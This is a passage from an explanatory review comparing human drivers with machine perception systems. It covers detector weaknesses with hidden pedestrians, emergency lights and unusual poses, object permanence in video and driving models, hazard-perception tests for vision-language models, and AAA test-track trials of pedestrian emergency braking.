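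An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.52 for frost, which looks far worse than the half-point loss in the earlier study. This is probably partly because choosing among 16 categories is harder than saying "car" or "no car". The newer test also includes images so badly damaged that people fail too. When Shen and colleagues retrained the model on about 12,000 altered pictures, its score for frost rose to 0.69. Much of this weakness therefore comes from the network's training data, and developers can reduce it.

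The study also found that people did equally well with several types of random noise, some of which they can hardly tell apart, but most of the networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. Two test conditions that look equivalent to an examiner could therefore differ in difficulty for the machine.

These models were all image classifiers, and none was part of a driving system. A classifier decides what a picture contains, but a vehicle needs a detector, which also has to locate each object in a crowded scene. Hu and colleagues designed their requirements to work for detectors too, but left that testing for later. The 2024 study again covered only classification. Other researchers have tested detectors under controlled conditions, mostly without human participants.

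### Partly hidden pedestrians

Pedestrians often appear from behind parked cars or other people. Public datasets of street images label how much of each person is hidden, but the labels are coarse and their definitions differ. "Heavy" occlusion means that more than 80% of the person is hidden in one dataset, and 35% to 75% in another. A partly hidden person may also be far away or in shadow, so a tester cannot tell which of these factors caused a system to miss them.

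Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, built a set of 724 images to isolate the effect of partial occlusion. The images contain 820 pedestrians, from fully visible to 99% hidden, some behind real objects and some behind objects the researchers pasted in. To measure how much of each person was visible, they located the body's joints and outline, then added up the exposed surface using a rule doctors use to estimate the extent of burns.

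The seven detectors tested were all trained on a general collection of photographs and based on designs from 2015 to 2019. In general, the share of pedestrians detected began to fall significantly once more than half the body was hidden. For RetinaNet, the weakest detector, the decline began when 30% was hidden. Hiding the head made no special difference. Each ten-point band of occlusion had at least 55 pedestrians, enough to show the overall decline, but the margin of error in a single band is up to 13 percentage points.

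Two of the detectors, SSD and SSDlite, still found most people at 60% occlusion, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false positives as some of the others. In one picture, SSD marked 84 supposed objects, including the pedestrian, to whom it gave a confidence of 22%. Faster R-CNN marked four objects and gave the pedestrian a confidence of 88%. In signal detection theory terms, SSD's high hit rate came at least partly from a low criterion, and a car that braked for everything SSD marked would often brake needlessly.

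Newer detectors still miss largely hidden pedestrians more often than visible ones. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a detector released in 2023, on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. On KITTI's test pictures, it missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average (17 metres compared with 13), so occlusion may not explain the whole difference.

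They also tried the standard remedies. Covering parts of people in the training pictures improved results on KITTI's hard cases but not on a second collection. When they tested a KITTI-trained detector on 350 street scenes from Lagos, Nigeria, its detection score fell from 0.88 to 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 1. A detector trained on the more varied CityPersons collection scored 0.74 on the same Lagos pictures. A test result from one city may therefore be a poor guide to performance in another, even if nothing is wrong with the camera or the light.

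They propose having the software recognise when a person is partly hidden. It estimates the distance to the pedestrian in two ways, from the person's apparent height and from the nearest surface in that part of the picture. If a parked car covers the person's legs, the nearest surface belongs to the car, so the two estimates differ. In one example they were 20.8 and 13.6 metres. Software that recognises this difference could plan more cautiously, but only for people it has already detected.

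### Posture, age and skin tone

A detector may also miss people who are in plain view. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) sorted nearly 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities by posture, using the angles between their joints. They ran eight detectors on the images, including versions of YOLOv12, which was new that year. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. The last group is particularly important because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

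They also measured the effect of hiding individual joints, and found that the lower body mattered more than the head and upper body. Cascade R-CNN, the best detector, missed about 8% of pedestrians at a medium confidence setting. Hiding the right knee raised its miss rate by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the right shoulder. A low wall or the bonnet of a parked car hides the legs, so it makes a pedestrian harder to detect than its size suggests.

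The main evidence on differences by age and skin tone is a little older. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, designed between 2015 and 2021, on 8,311 street pictures in which two people had labelled the pedestrians' apparent age and gender. The share of children the detectors missed was 20 percentage points higher than the share of adults. The gap between women and men was 1.2 points overall, though the detectors missed significantly more women at night. The gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people was 0.4 points.

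Li and colleagues only labelled pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, so the children they counted were not tiny figures in the distance. But a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult standing in the same place, which may explain part of the gap in detection. An undetected child is at the same risk whatever the cause, but the cause matters to an engineer, who could respond with a sharper camera or with more training images of children.

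The skin-tone result rests on 3,513 labels from one American collection, because the European pictures had too few dark-skinned pedestrians to analyse. The gap may be wider in the dark. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which precision was 2.8% lower for darker-skinned people in low light, and another in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. They did not repeat either measurement, so their results for the newest detectors cover posture but not age or skin tone.

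### Flashing emergency lights

Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, tested whether emergency lights interfere with vehicle detection. They suspected this because Teslas with driver assistance engaged had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented cases. They fixed red and blue emergency lights to a white Honda and filmed it with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, first with the lights off and then on. They repeated the test with six other driver-assistance cameras, five of them inexpensive add-on units, and ran four open-source detectors on the recordings.

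The detectors recognised the Honda with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but with the lights on, confidence fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In two frames from the Tesla camera, a detector's confidence was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. The fluctuations followed the lights, and in a test with a blue light, both its brightness and the detectors' confidence peaked about 1.3 times a second. A car at 65 mph travels about 22 metres between peaks.

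The effect was strongest in the dark and also depended on the colour of the lights. With blue lights alone, Faster R-CNN recognised the car at a confidence of 0.9 in about 90% of frames, but with red and blue lights its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames.

Feldman and colleagues did not have access to Tesla's detector, and they acknowledge that the real crashes may have had other causes. Their experiment shows that the Tesla camera records images that can cause errors in common detectors, but not that the car's own software made such errors. They did not test people, who may also find flashing lights dazzling at night, although an attentive driver would normally slow down on seeing them.

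### Unusual poses and viewing time

An overturned car or a fallen motorcycle is a familiar object at an unfamiliar angle. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people and models recognize objects at such angles. It used computer-generated objects of 51 kinds, each shown upright or rotated on a blank background. People and models chose between two names for each object. Of the 24 people who took part, half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. All of them later saw the pictures again without a time limit.

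| Observer | Correct, upright | Correct, rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The last three are general-purpose vision-language models from 2024, since replaced by newer versions. Gemini was already almost level with people who had unlimited time, so the results do not show that machines in general cannot handle unusual poses. The vision networks clearly had trouble, but the researchers had selected almost half of the rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong. On those pictures the five networks averaged 54%, little better than guessing. On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had recognised, they averaged 80%,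 still well below people.

People who saw each image for 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the networks but made different mistakes. All the networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs looked like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade. The networks could use its fine pattern. An automated vehicle could therefore make as many errors as a human driver but make them where other road users do not expect them.

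### When a comparison is fair

Ollikka and colleagues' table supports opposite conclusions, depending on how long people could look at each picture. The vision networks were nearly as good as people who had 40 milliseconds, but more than 30 percentage points behind people who had as long as they wanted. Experimenters often keep the viewing time short because these networks process a picture in a single pass, and a brief display followed by noise limits people to something similar. That is fair if the aim is to find out whether networks and brains work alike.

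Comparisons meant to inform road safety are better when they give people as much time as a driver would have. With no time limit, Ollikka and colleagues' participants took two seconds on average, enough for a car at 45 mph to cover about 40 metres. Drivers often have that long, but not always. The limits that Hu and colleagues measured at 200 milliseconds probably understate what a driver can see when able to keep looking at a car ahead, so a system that meets them might still do worse than such a driver.

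The choice of answers can also favour either people or models. The models in Shen and colleagues' study normally choose among 1,000 labels, and the researchers converted these to the same 16 categories that people had. People and models may still use identical options differently. A person who sees the words "stretcher" and "matchstick" can reconsider the picture, but the vision networks in Ollikka and colleagues' study could not.

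A detector's miss rate also depends on its criterion, the minimum confidence at which a detection counts. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that the detector ALFNet missed 7% of pedestrians when every detection counted and 61% when only detections with at least 75% confidence counted. Comparing either figure with a human miss rate requires knowing how often the detector and the humans each raise false alarms.

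Psychologists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) summarises an influential argument by Firestone (2020) that the same distinction applies to comparisons of people and machines, since a difference in scores may come from how each was tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, for example, that people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

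Human scores may also depend on who is tested and what incentives they have. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, warns that its averages describe internet workers paid at a given rate, and that better incentives or a different group might change them. Hu and colleagues and Shen and colleagues recruited from the same website. They screened out careless participants, but they did not test people as drivers, who have a stronger reason to concentrate.

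The distinction is useful to engineers, but it cannot excuse a vehicle's failure. If SSD marks a pedestrian at 22% confidence, the network contains information that better processing might bring out, but the pedestrian's safety depends on what the car does at that moment. It is reasonable to judge a system by its performance if the test conditions match those on the road and the system is compared with an attentive human driver in the same conditions.

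By that standard, most of the detector studies above are incomplete as comparisons, because they show where detectors do badly but not how people would have done. The labels give some evidence of human performance, because someone had to find a pedestrian in an ordinary street picture to label it. But that person could study the still picture for as long as necessary, which no driver can do.

### From still pictures to a moving vehicle

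A vehicle with lidar and radar has other ways to detect what its camera misses. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness and camera glare affect it much less, and radar does not use visible light. Results from single camera pictures therefore apply mainly to camera-only systems and much less to a vehicle like Waymo's. However, a parked van blocks a lidar's view of a child much as it blocks a camera's. Adding artificial frost to a picture also does not show how real ice would affect a lidar.

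Successive frames also help, but how much depends on why the detector failed. A pedestrian largely hidden behind a car is still there, in much the same posture, a third of a second later. That is about ten frames of video, and a detector that misses the person in the first frame is likely to miss them in the next nine. If each miss were independent, a detector that missed such a pedestrian in 27% of frames, as in Onyenweaku and colleagues' test, would have a two-in-a-million chance of missing the person in all ten.

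Feldman and colleagues tested whether tracking an object from frame to frame made up for detections lost because of flashing lights. They added three common tracking programs to one of their detectors, and none made up for the loss. They tested only one recording, and a manufacturer's tracker may be better. A moving scene also contains information that a still picture lacks, such as a pedestrian's walking speed, which both drivers and automated vehicles can use to anticipate where the pedestrian will be.

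## Tests of hidden road users and developing hazards

A driver who sees a child walk behind a parked van knows that the child is still there. Psychologists call this knowledge object permanence. Driving software needs some equivalent, because software that plans only around what its sensors currently detect will plan as if the road were clear. Drivers also anticipate children they have not seen, for example by slowing down when a ball rolls out from between parked cars. Researchers have tested machines for both abilities, but mostly with research software and general-purpose models rather than complete vehicles.

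### An experiment with a screen and a box

The psychologist Jean Piaget believed that infants develop object permanence gradually, by acting on the things around them. This is hard to test because a baby who does not search for a hidden toy may know that the toy exists but be unable to search. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman published an experiment that required infants only to look. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In a possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In an impossible event, it swung the full 180 degrees, through the space the box had occupied.

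The infants looked longer at the impossible event even though it showed the full swing they had already grown tired of, so a preference for novelty does not explain the result. A control experiment, in which the box stood beside the screen and out of its way, also supported the interpretation that infants expected the hidden box to be there and to stop the screen. Some psychologists have since disputed this, suggesting that infants who had not quite tired of the full swing preferred it because it was familiar.

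The method suits machines because it does not require language. An experimenter prepares two versions of a scene that differ only in what happens to the hidden object. If the software predicts video, the experimenter can check which version its prediction resembles more. If the software drives, the experimenter can check whether its list of nearby objects still includes the hidden object and whether its planned path leaves room for that object.

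Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, based some of their tasks on Baillargeon's experiments with infants. They gave video models the first half of a five-second animation, such as an object passing behind a barrier, and had them generate the second half. Twenty people then compared the results of 14 models in pairs. The resulting ranking does not show how often even the best model gets the scene right. The models also had to draw the object, whereas infants only have to look, so a model might retain the object but draw it badly.

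### What video models keep of a hidden object

In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) applied the two-version method to general video models, none of which drives a car. They mainly tested V-JEPA 2, which has an encoder that turns video into an internal description and a predictor that fills in the description of any region withheld from the encoder.

In the researchers' computer-drawn scenes, a ball moved along a row at constant speed. They then began to withhold the strip containing the ball's path. In one version, the ball carried on inside the strip, and in the other it vanished. They compared the predictor's output for the strip with the encoder's description of each version. The score is the share of 60 scenes in which the output was closer to the description of the version with the ball.

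ViT-H, one of the three model sizes, scored 92% immediately after the ball disappeared and 0% about a quarter of a second later. In scenes that had never contained a ball, it scored 30% and 0%. It did somewhat better with a ball that had stopped moving, averaging 41%, while the other two sizes averaged 16% and 13%. Copying the last visible view would have scored at least 97%.

Information about the hidden ball was available to the predictor. A simple statistical readout of the encoder's description correctly identified whether a closed box contained a ball in at least 91% of cases, for as long as the clips lasted. Half a second after the box closed, the same readout found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes. In a person, this would be closer to forgetting the ball than to not seeing it. The figures depend on the test conditions. When the researchers also withheld 90% of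 the rest of the picture, as in the model's original training, ViT-H retained the moving ball in its predictions for 1.1 seconds.

Another model, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B, retained a ball inside a stationary box for more than two seconds but lost one carried in a moving box.

A small amount of extra training, 3,000 steps on scenes with containers, raised the V-JEPA 2 predictor's score for a ball inside a moving box from 5% or less to 100%. But the predictor had learned a fixed assumption that the ball was still there. When later frames showed that a moving ball had gone, it still favoured the ball being present in 65% to 100% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds.

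The model's score on IntPhys, a public test of intuitive physics, also rose, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training without any containers raised the score just as much, so a good result on a general physics test is poor evidence that a model keeps track of hidden objects.

### A planner that drops hidden road users

*BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in driving software. It builds on SparseDrive, an end-to-end research system that plans a path using six cameras. SparseDrive keeps an entry for each road user and refines it with every new set of pictures, but the entry fades or disappears once the road user is out of sight. In one example, another vehicle hides a road user, SparseDrive drops the entry, and its planned path crosses the route the hidden road user then takes.

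Much of the trouble comes from the training data. Papais and colleagues used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 drives in which people have drawn a box around each road user. Developers normally discard the boxes that no lidar or radar signal reached, which hold about 30% of road users at any moment. Some of these road users are behind other vehicles, and others are out of range or out of view. A system trained on the remaining boxes learns to treat hidden road users as absent, and the usual scoring counts a correct guess about one as a false alarm.

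The researchers restored 266,000 discarded boxes and reconstructed about 130,000 more, mostly by projecting a road user's movement forward from its last known position. They then built BeyondSight, which adds two steps to SparseDrive. The first projects each road user's entry forward from its past movement, without using the current camera images. The second merges the result with what the cameras now show.

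They also selected 600 high-occlusion samples, each with a hidden moving road user whose future path came within 12 metres of the car's planned path over four seconds.

| Measure | SparseDrive | BeyondSight |
|---|---|---|
| Detection score, visible road users (0 to 1) | 0.415 | 0.421 |
| Detection score, hidden road users (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.249 |
| Distance from the human driver's path, all samples | 0.61 m | 0.54 m |
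| Distance from the human driver's path, 600 high-occlusion samples | 0.64 m | 0.56 m |
| Collision rate of planned paths, all samples | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Collision rate of planned paths, 600 high-occlusion samples | 0.163% | 0.08% |

Detection of hidden road users clearly improved, and the improvement required both new labels and a memory step. Adding the memory step with the old labels left the score at 0, and using the new labels without the memory step raised it to only 0.021. Using both raised it to 0.126, and further changes brought it to 0.249.

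The effect on planning is less certain. The collision rate in the high-occlusion samples halved, but 0.163% of 600 is only about one planned path. The planned paths also moved 8 centimetres closer to the human driver's in these samples, hardly more than the 7 centimetres in the full set. If the improvement came mainly from remembering hidden road users, it should probably be larger where they matter most. No car followed any of these paths. The researchers compared each plan with a recording of a human drive, so they could not observe how other road users would have reacted to it.

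Performance falls the longer a road user stays hidden:

| Time hidden | Hidden road users retained | Retained entries that match no hidden road user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 seconds | 62% | 85% |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 53% | 89% |
| 4 to 6 seconds | 35% | 98% |

These figures already make allowance for uncertainty, because the scoring accepts a larger position error as time passes. The extra tolerance is

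αt + βvt + γat²

where t is the time hidden, and v and a are the road user's speed and acceleration when last detected. For pedestrians, α is 0.26, β is 0.15 and γ is 0.18. A pedestrian who was walking steadily at 1.4 m/s therefore gets about 0.9 metres of extra tolerance after two seconds.

The last column of the table is more worrying because it shows that, even in the first two seconds, most of the hidden road users in BeyondSight's memory don't exist. Many of these false entries probably have low confidence scores, and they did not make planning worse on average, but a car that braked for all of them would brake too often to be usable. V-JEPA 2's retrained predictor also erred towards false alarms.

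BeyondSight also depends on a road user having been visible earlier and moving predictably afterwards. Its reconstructed labels assume smooth movement, so they leave out a child who stops behind a van and then runs. The memory slowed the software only from 6.1 to 6.0 frames per second on one graphics card, so computing load is no reason for a developer to leave it out.

### Putting a hazard test to a vision-language model

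In a hazard perception test, people click when a danger starts to develop. Researchers have adapted the test for vision-language models in several ways, and the choice of pictures, scoring and human comparison affects how a result should be interpreted.

One option is to have the model mark where a hazard is likely to develop. In *INSIGHT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one person look at each of 1,000 road pictures for up to five seconds and mark the area most likely to become hazardous. They then trained a model to give the coordinates of that area and explain the danger in words. Two other people reviewed only 100 of the pictures, so the model's score essentially measures its agreement with one person, who could choose only one hazard per picture and could not see anything move.

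Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, came closer to the human test by using video and scoring the timing. They took about 200 dashcam clips of unexpected hazards, such as a deer crossing the road, in which people had marked when each hazard began and ended. The CLIP model measured how well each frame matched one caption about a hazard and another about normal driving. The system raised an alarm when the difference between the two scores exceeded a threshold.

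The score for each hazard is the time during which the alarm and the hazard coincide, divided by the total time covered by either. A second score does the same for periods without a hazard. With P and N as the averages of the two, the combined score is

1 − √[(1 − P)² + (1 − N)²] / √2

A perfect system scores 1. Suppose a hazard lasts from second 4 to second 8. An alarm from second 3 to second 7 overlaps the hazard for three of the five seconds they cover together, so it scores 0.6. An alarm from second 5 to second 9 also scores 0.6. A driver would much prefer the early alarm, which gives two more seconds to brake.

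Hazard tests for people usually reward early detection. In *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips*, the British transport research company TRL gave people a higher score the earlier in its development they detected a hazard. TRL compared drivers who had held a licence for at least ten years with learners and people who had not yet started to learn. If a test measures a real driving skill, the experienced group should do better. Tests for machines have no obvious equivalent of this check, because no group of models is known in advance to be good at anticipating hazards.

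Greer and colleagues' test improves on the official British one by including enough ordinary driving to make about half of the frames hazard-free. According to *Hazard perception test*, every clip in the British test contains at least one developing hazard, so the test cannot show how a candidate behaves when there is none. But Greer and colleagues tuned the alarm thresholds on the labelled hazard videos, which probably makes their results look better than they would be on new roads.

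Direct comparisons with people are scarce. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026) gave people and models the same sequences of pictures and the same multiple-choice questions. Its human baseline began with three specialists (a researcher in autonomous systems, a graduate student in computer vision and an automotive engineer), who cannot represent ordinary drivers. Other researchers have given language models clips from the official British test, or compared a model's ratings of risk in still pictures with people's. None of this work compares how early a driving system and a representative group of drivers respond to the same developing hazard, so no one can yet express a driving system's hazard perception as a percentile of human performance.

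### Whether a hazard rating survives a change to the picture

A useful hazard rating should not change just because the picture becomes slightly blurred. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, tested this with the same caption-matching model, CLIP. Six captions described hazards, such as a cyclist in the lane, and five described safe scenes, such as a clear road. The hazard score was

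Λ = highest match with a hazard caption − highest match with a safe caption

and a positive score counted as a hazard. Richards altered 2,000 road pictures in seven ways, each at five strengths, and recorded how often the verdict changed.

| Change | Verdict changed | From hazard to safe | From safe to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Occlusion | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% |
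| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% |
| Lower resolution | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Average | 14.4% | 9.6% | 4.8% |

About one verdict in seven changed, twice as often towards "safe" as towards "hazard". Blur and darkness, which should make a driver more careful, mostly made the rating less cautious. Some of the image alterations were large. Occlusion covered between 5% and 60% of the picture, and the averages combine mild and severe versions. Richards had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so some of the changed verdicts may have corrected a mistake.

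Occlusion had the opposite effect to most of the other changes. This is more likely to be because a large patch over the road matches captions such as the one about a stopped vehicle blocking traffic than because CLIP's output reflected the possibility of something hidden.

*It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) gives further reason to doubt that these scores reflect the hazard itself. The study examined CLIP-based safety scores in simulations where software learns by trial and error. The scores changed before contact with a hazard, but the change was stronger when hazards were far away, and it did not appear with captions that explicitly mentioned collisions. About 73% of the change remained when the researchers measured only what all the captions had in common. Such a score can help software learn to behave more safely without detecting any particular danger. The study covered one version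 of CLIP in a few simulations and does not reject vision-language safety scores in general.

### The risk from each road user

A planner needs estimates of who might be hit and how soon, so a general warning about a scene is of limited use. In *NuRisk*, Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025) tested models on the risk posed by individual road users. To keep perception errors separate from reasoning errors, they replaced camera images with sequences of diagrams that showed the road from above and every road user within 30 metres of the car. The models rated each road user from 0 (collision) to 5 (lowest risk). The correct ratings came from a formula based on distance and time to collision.

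Random guessing among the six levels would be right about 17% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 15% with basic instructions and 33% once the instructions explained the safety measures and their thresholds. No other model did better from diagrams alone. When the researchers also supplied positions, speeds and accelerations as text, Gemini's score rose to 92%.

The gap shows that the model could work out a risk level from numbers but could not reliably recover those numbers from a sequence of pictures. The 92% is not evidence of skill in anticipating danger, because the text supplies the quantities the formula uses to calculate the answer. A commercial vehicle's sensors do measure positions and speeds, so in practice a language model could receive them too.

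Gao and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 50,000 examples. It scored 41% when given diagrams and took 10.2 seconds per answer, compared with about 45 seconds for Gemini. A car at 30 mph travels about 137 metres in 10.2 seconds. People checked a sample of the labels, but nobody took the test, so it is unclear how well a driver would read the same diagrams. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more accurate and faster.

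### Plausible answers without a picture

A model can also give a sensible answer about a road when it has no usable picture of it. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a benchmark called DriveBench to find out how often this happens. They tested 12 models on its 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. They ran the tests with clear pictures, with pictures degraded in 15 ways, such as by rain, darkness or a failed camera, and with no picture at all.

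The models often scored about as well without a picture as with one. They filled in details from general knowledge and from hints in the question, and the usual scoring methods, including marking by another language model, counted many of these invented details as correct. The models recognised damaged pictures to some extent, but mentioned the damage only when asked about it.

Part of the explanation is that ordinary driving is repetitive. In DriveLM, the dataset behind DriveBench, the correct answer to questions about the car's future movement was "going straight" in 78.6% of cases. A model that always gives this answer scores well on these questions but misses every turn, so Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers in DriveBench. They also removed many questions that depended on movement over time and favoured those that GPT-4o could answer from a single picture. This selection makes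 the benchmark fairer to the models but leaves out much of what hazard perception involves.

Removing the picture is an easy control that any hazard test for machines could include. If the score barely falls, the test is not measuring perception. This control has the same purpose as the rule in the British test that gives zero to a candidate who clicks continuously.

### A child behind a parked van

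Suppose a car is approaching a parked van at 30 mph. A child walks along the pavement, disappears behind the van, and steps into the road when the car is 15 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², it travels 6.7 metres before braking and hits the child at about 18 mph. At 20 mph, the same car would stop in about 10 metres, almost five metres short of the child.

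The car has to slow down here while the child is still hidden, because even instant recognition once the child appears would not be enough. It can fail to slow down for four reasons, which a tester can separate by changing one part of the scene at a time.

| Failure | What the tester changes | Result that points to this failure |
|---|---|---|
| Not seeing | Moves the van away, then varies the child's clothing or the light | The car brakes in time only when the child is easy to see |
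| Forgetting | Lets the car see the child first, then varies how long the child stays behind the van | The car slows after a short wait but not after a long one |
| Not anticipating | Keeps the child out of sight from the start, with or without a ball rolling into the road | The car slows for a visible child at the kerb but not for the ball |
| Not slowing | Leaves the scene alone and reads the software's internal record | The record shows the danger, but the car keeps its speed |

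In the forgetting test, the child must always emerge when the car is the same distance away, so that only the time the child is hidden varies. Plotting how often the car slows against this time gives a psychometric curve, whose threshold is the hidden time at which the car slows in half of the trials. If the car does not slow even after the child has been hidden very briefly, the tester cannot tell from its behaviour whether it lost track of the child or kept track and still did not slow, so the last test needs the internal record. If the developer will not provide one, the tester can only report that the car failed to slow.

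The tester also needs trials with the van alone. A car that slows to 20 mph for every parked van would pass the forgetting and anticipation tests without remembering or anticipating anything. Slowing every time may be good driving on a narrow residential street, but on a long road lined with parked vans it would be a nuisance, and other drivers might overtake dangerously.

Existing machine tests cover parts of this sequence. Detector studies with partly hidden pedestrians address seeing. Papais and colleagues and Xie and Alanwar address forgetting, though BeyondSight's memory could not help if the child was behind the van from the start. Questions put to vision-language models are meant to address anticipation. NuRisk would miss this case because its diagrams show only recorded road users, so a child no sensor had recorded would get no risk rating. None of the tests of general models shows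 whether a car would slow down.

### From an answer to a driving action

A model can describe a hazard correctly without affecting how the car drives. Even within one driving system, the answers to questions may contradict the object detection. *Commit2Drive* (2026) compares the two in a driving model called ORION, using a simulator that supplied the correct answers. ORION's hazard detection was right 95.5% of the time, and its verbal answers were right 87.0% of the time. The two contradicted each other in 12.9% of the frames scored, and the verbal answer was wrong in 84% of those cases. A tester who only asked ORION questions would therefore underestimate its hazard detection, but could easily overestimate that of another system.

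Understanding a scene also doesn't reliably lead to better steering. Greer and colleagues fed a vision-language model's summary of the whole scene into a trajectory planner, but the planned paths became no more accurate. They also describe earlier work on models that reason plausibly about a scene and then choose an unsafe path. Specific, passenger-style instructions that referred to objects in the scene helped more, preventing some rare but severe planning errors.

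Most of these tests also used models that do not drive commercial vehicles. CLIP, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 are general models, and SparseDrive is a research system trained on a public dataset. Waymo's vision-language model is only one part of its system, so a weakness in a general model is a good reason to test Waymo's vehicles for the same weakness but does not show that they have it. Commercial software may do better than SparseDrive with hidden road users, since conventional tracking programs often continue to track an object for a short time after the sensors lose it.

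The developers could settle much of this by running the same tests on their own software and publishing the results. Until they do, an outside tester who wants to know how a production car behaves when a child is hidden behind a van has to stage the scene with a dummy and measure the car's speed.

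## Test-track trials with dummy pedestrians and vehicles

Motoring clubs, insurers and universities have for years driven production cars at dummy pedestrians and vehicles on closed tracks and recorded what the cars do. Most published trials test automatic emergency braking, a few test driver assistance, and hardly any test an automated driving system.

### How a track trial works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring organisation AAA, sets out the procedure. AAA used a jointed dummy the size of an average man, standing on a low robotic platform. Satellite positioning tracked both the car and the platform, so the dummy could reach the same point at the same moment in every run. The car travelled at 25 mph (40 km/h). The dummy started 4 metres to one side and crossed at a walking pace of 5 km/h, timed so that the middle of the bumper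 would hit it if nothing intervened. It began moving about 3.6 seconds before the planned impact, when the car was 40 metres from that point.

A test driver held the speed steady. If the car gave a warning, the driver lifted off the accelerator within half a second and did nothing else. A sensor on the brake pedal confirmed that the driver had not braked. AAA repeated any run in which the car's speed was off by more than 1.6 km/h or the dummy strayed more than 10 centimetres from its path. After at least five valid runs, the testers changed one condition, either the light or the dummy's clothing, and started again.

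A trial also needs runs without a dummy. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked car on a rope, then repeated the scene with the parked car alone. One driving model had no collisions, but only because it barely moved, even without the dummy. AAA reported no runs without a dummy, so its results give hit rates but no false-alarm rates.

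### Detecting, warning, slowing and avoiding

A car can detect a pedestrian without warning the driver, warn without braking, and brake without avoiding the collision. Origo's *Ködben, esőben szenvednek a gyalogosfelismerők* (2026) reports that the German motoring club ADAC saw several of these failures when it tested cars with a dummy pedestrian in a hall that simulates fog, heavy rain and low sun. A Tesla recognised the dummy in all conditions but several times did not react to it. A Mercedes CLA, the best car overall, once recognised the dummy and started to brake, then released the brakes and ran it over. A BYD's system barely worked in rain or fog and did not notify the driver of this.

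Braking can make a collision less severe even when the car still hits the dummy. In one of AAA's night runs, a Honda Accord braked from 40 km/h to 17.5 km/h before impact, which removed about four-fifths of the car's kinetic energy. A simple count of collisions does not distinguish this run from one at full speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, awards points for the average reduction in speed over three runs at each test speed, as its *Front crash prevention* describes.

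### AAA's results by day and night

AAA tested recent versions of the four models it had tested in 2019 and ran the night trials with dipped headlights and no street lighting. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility | 2019 model, night, ordinary clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
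| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 of 16 |

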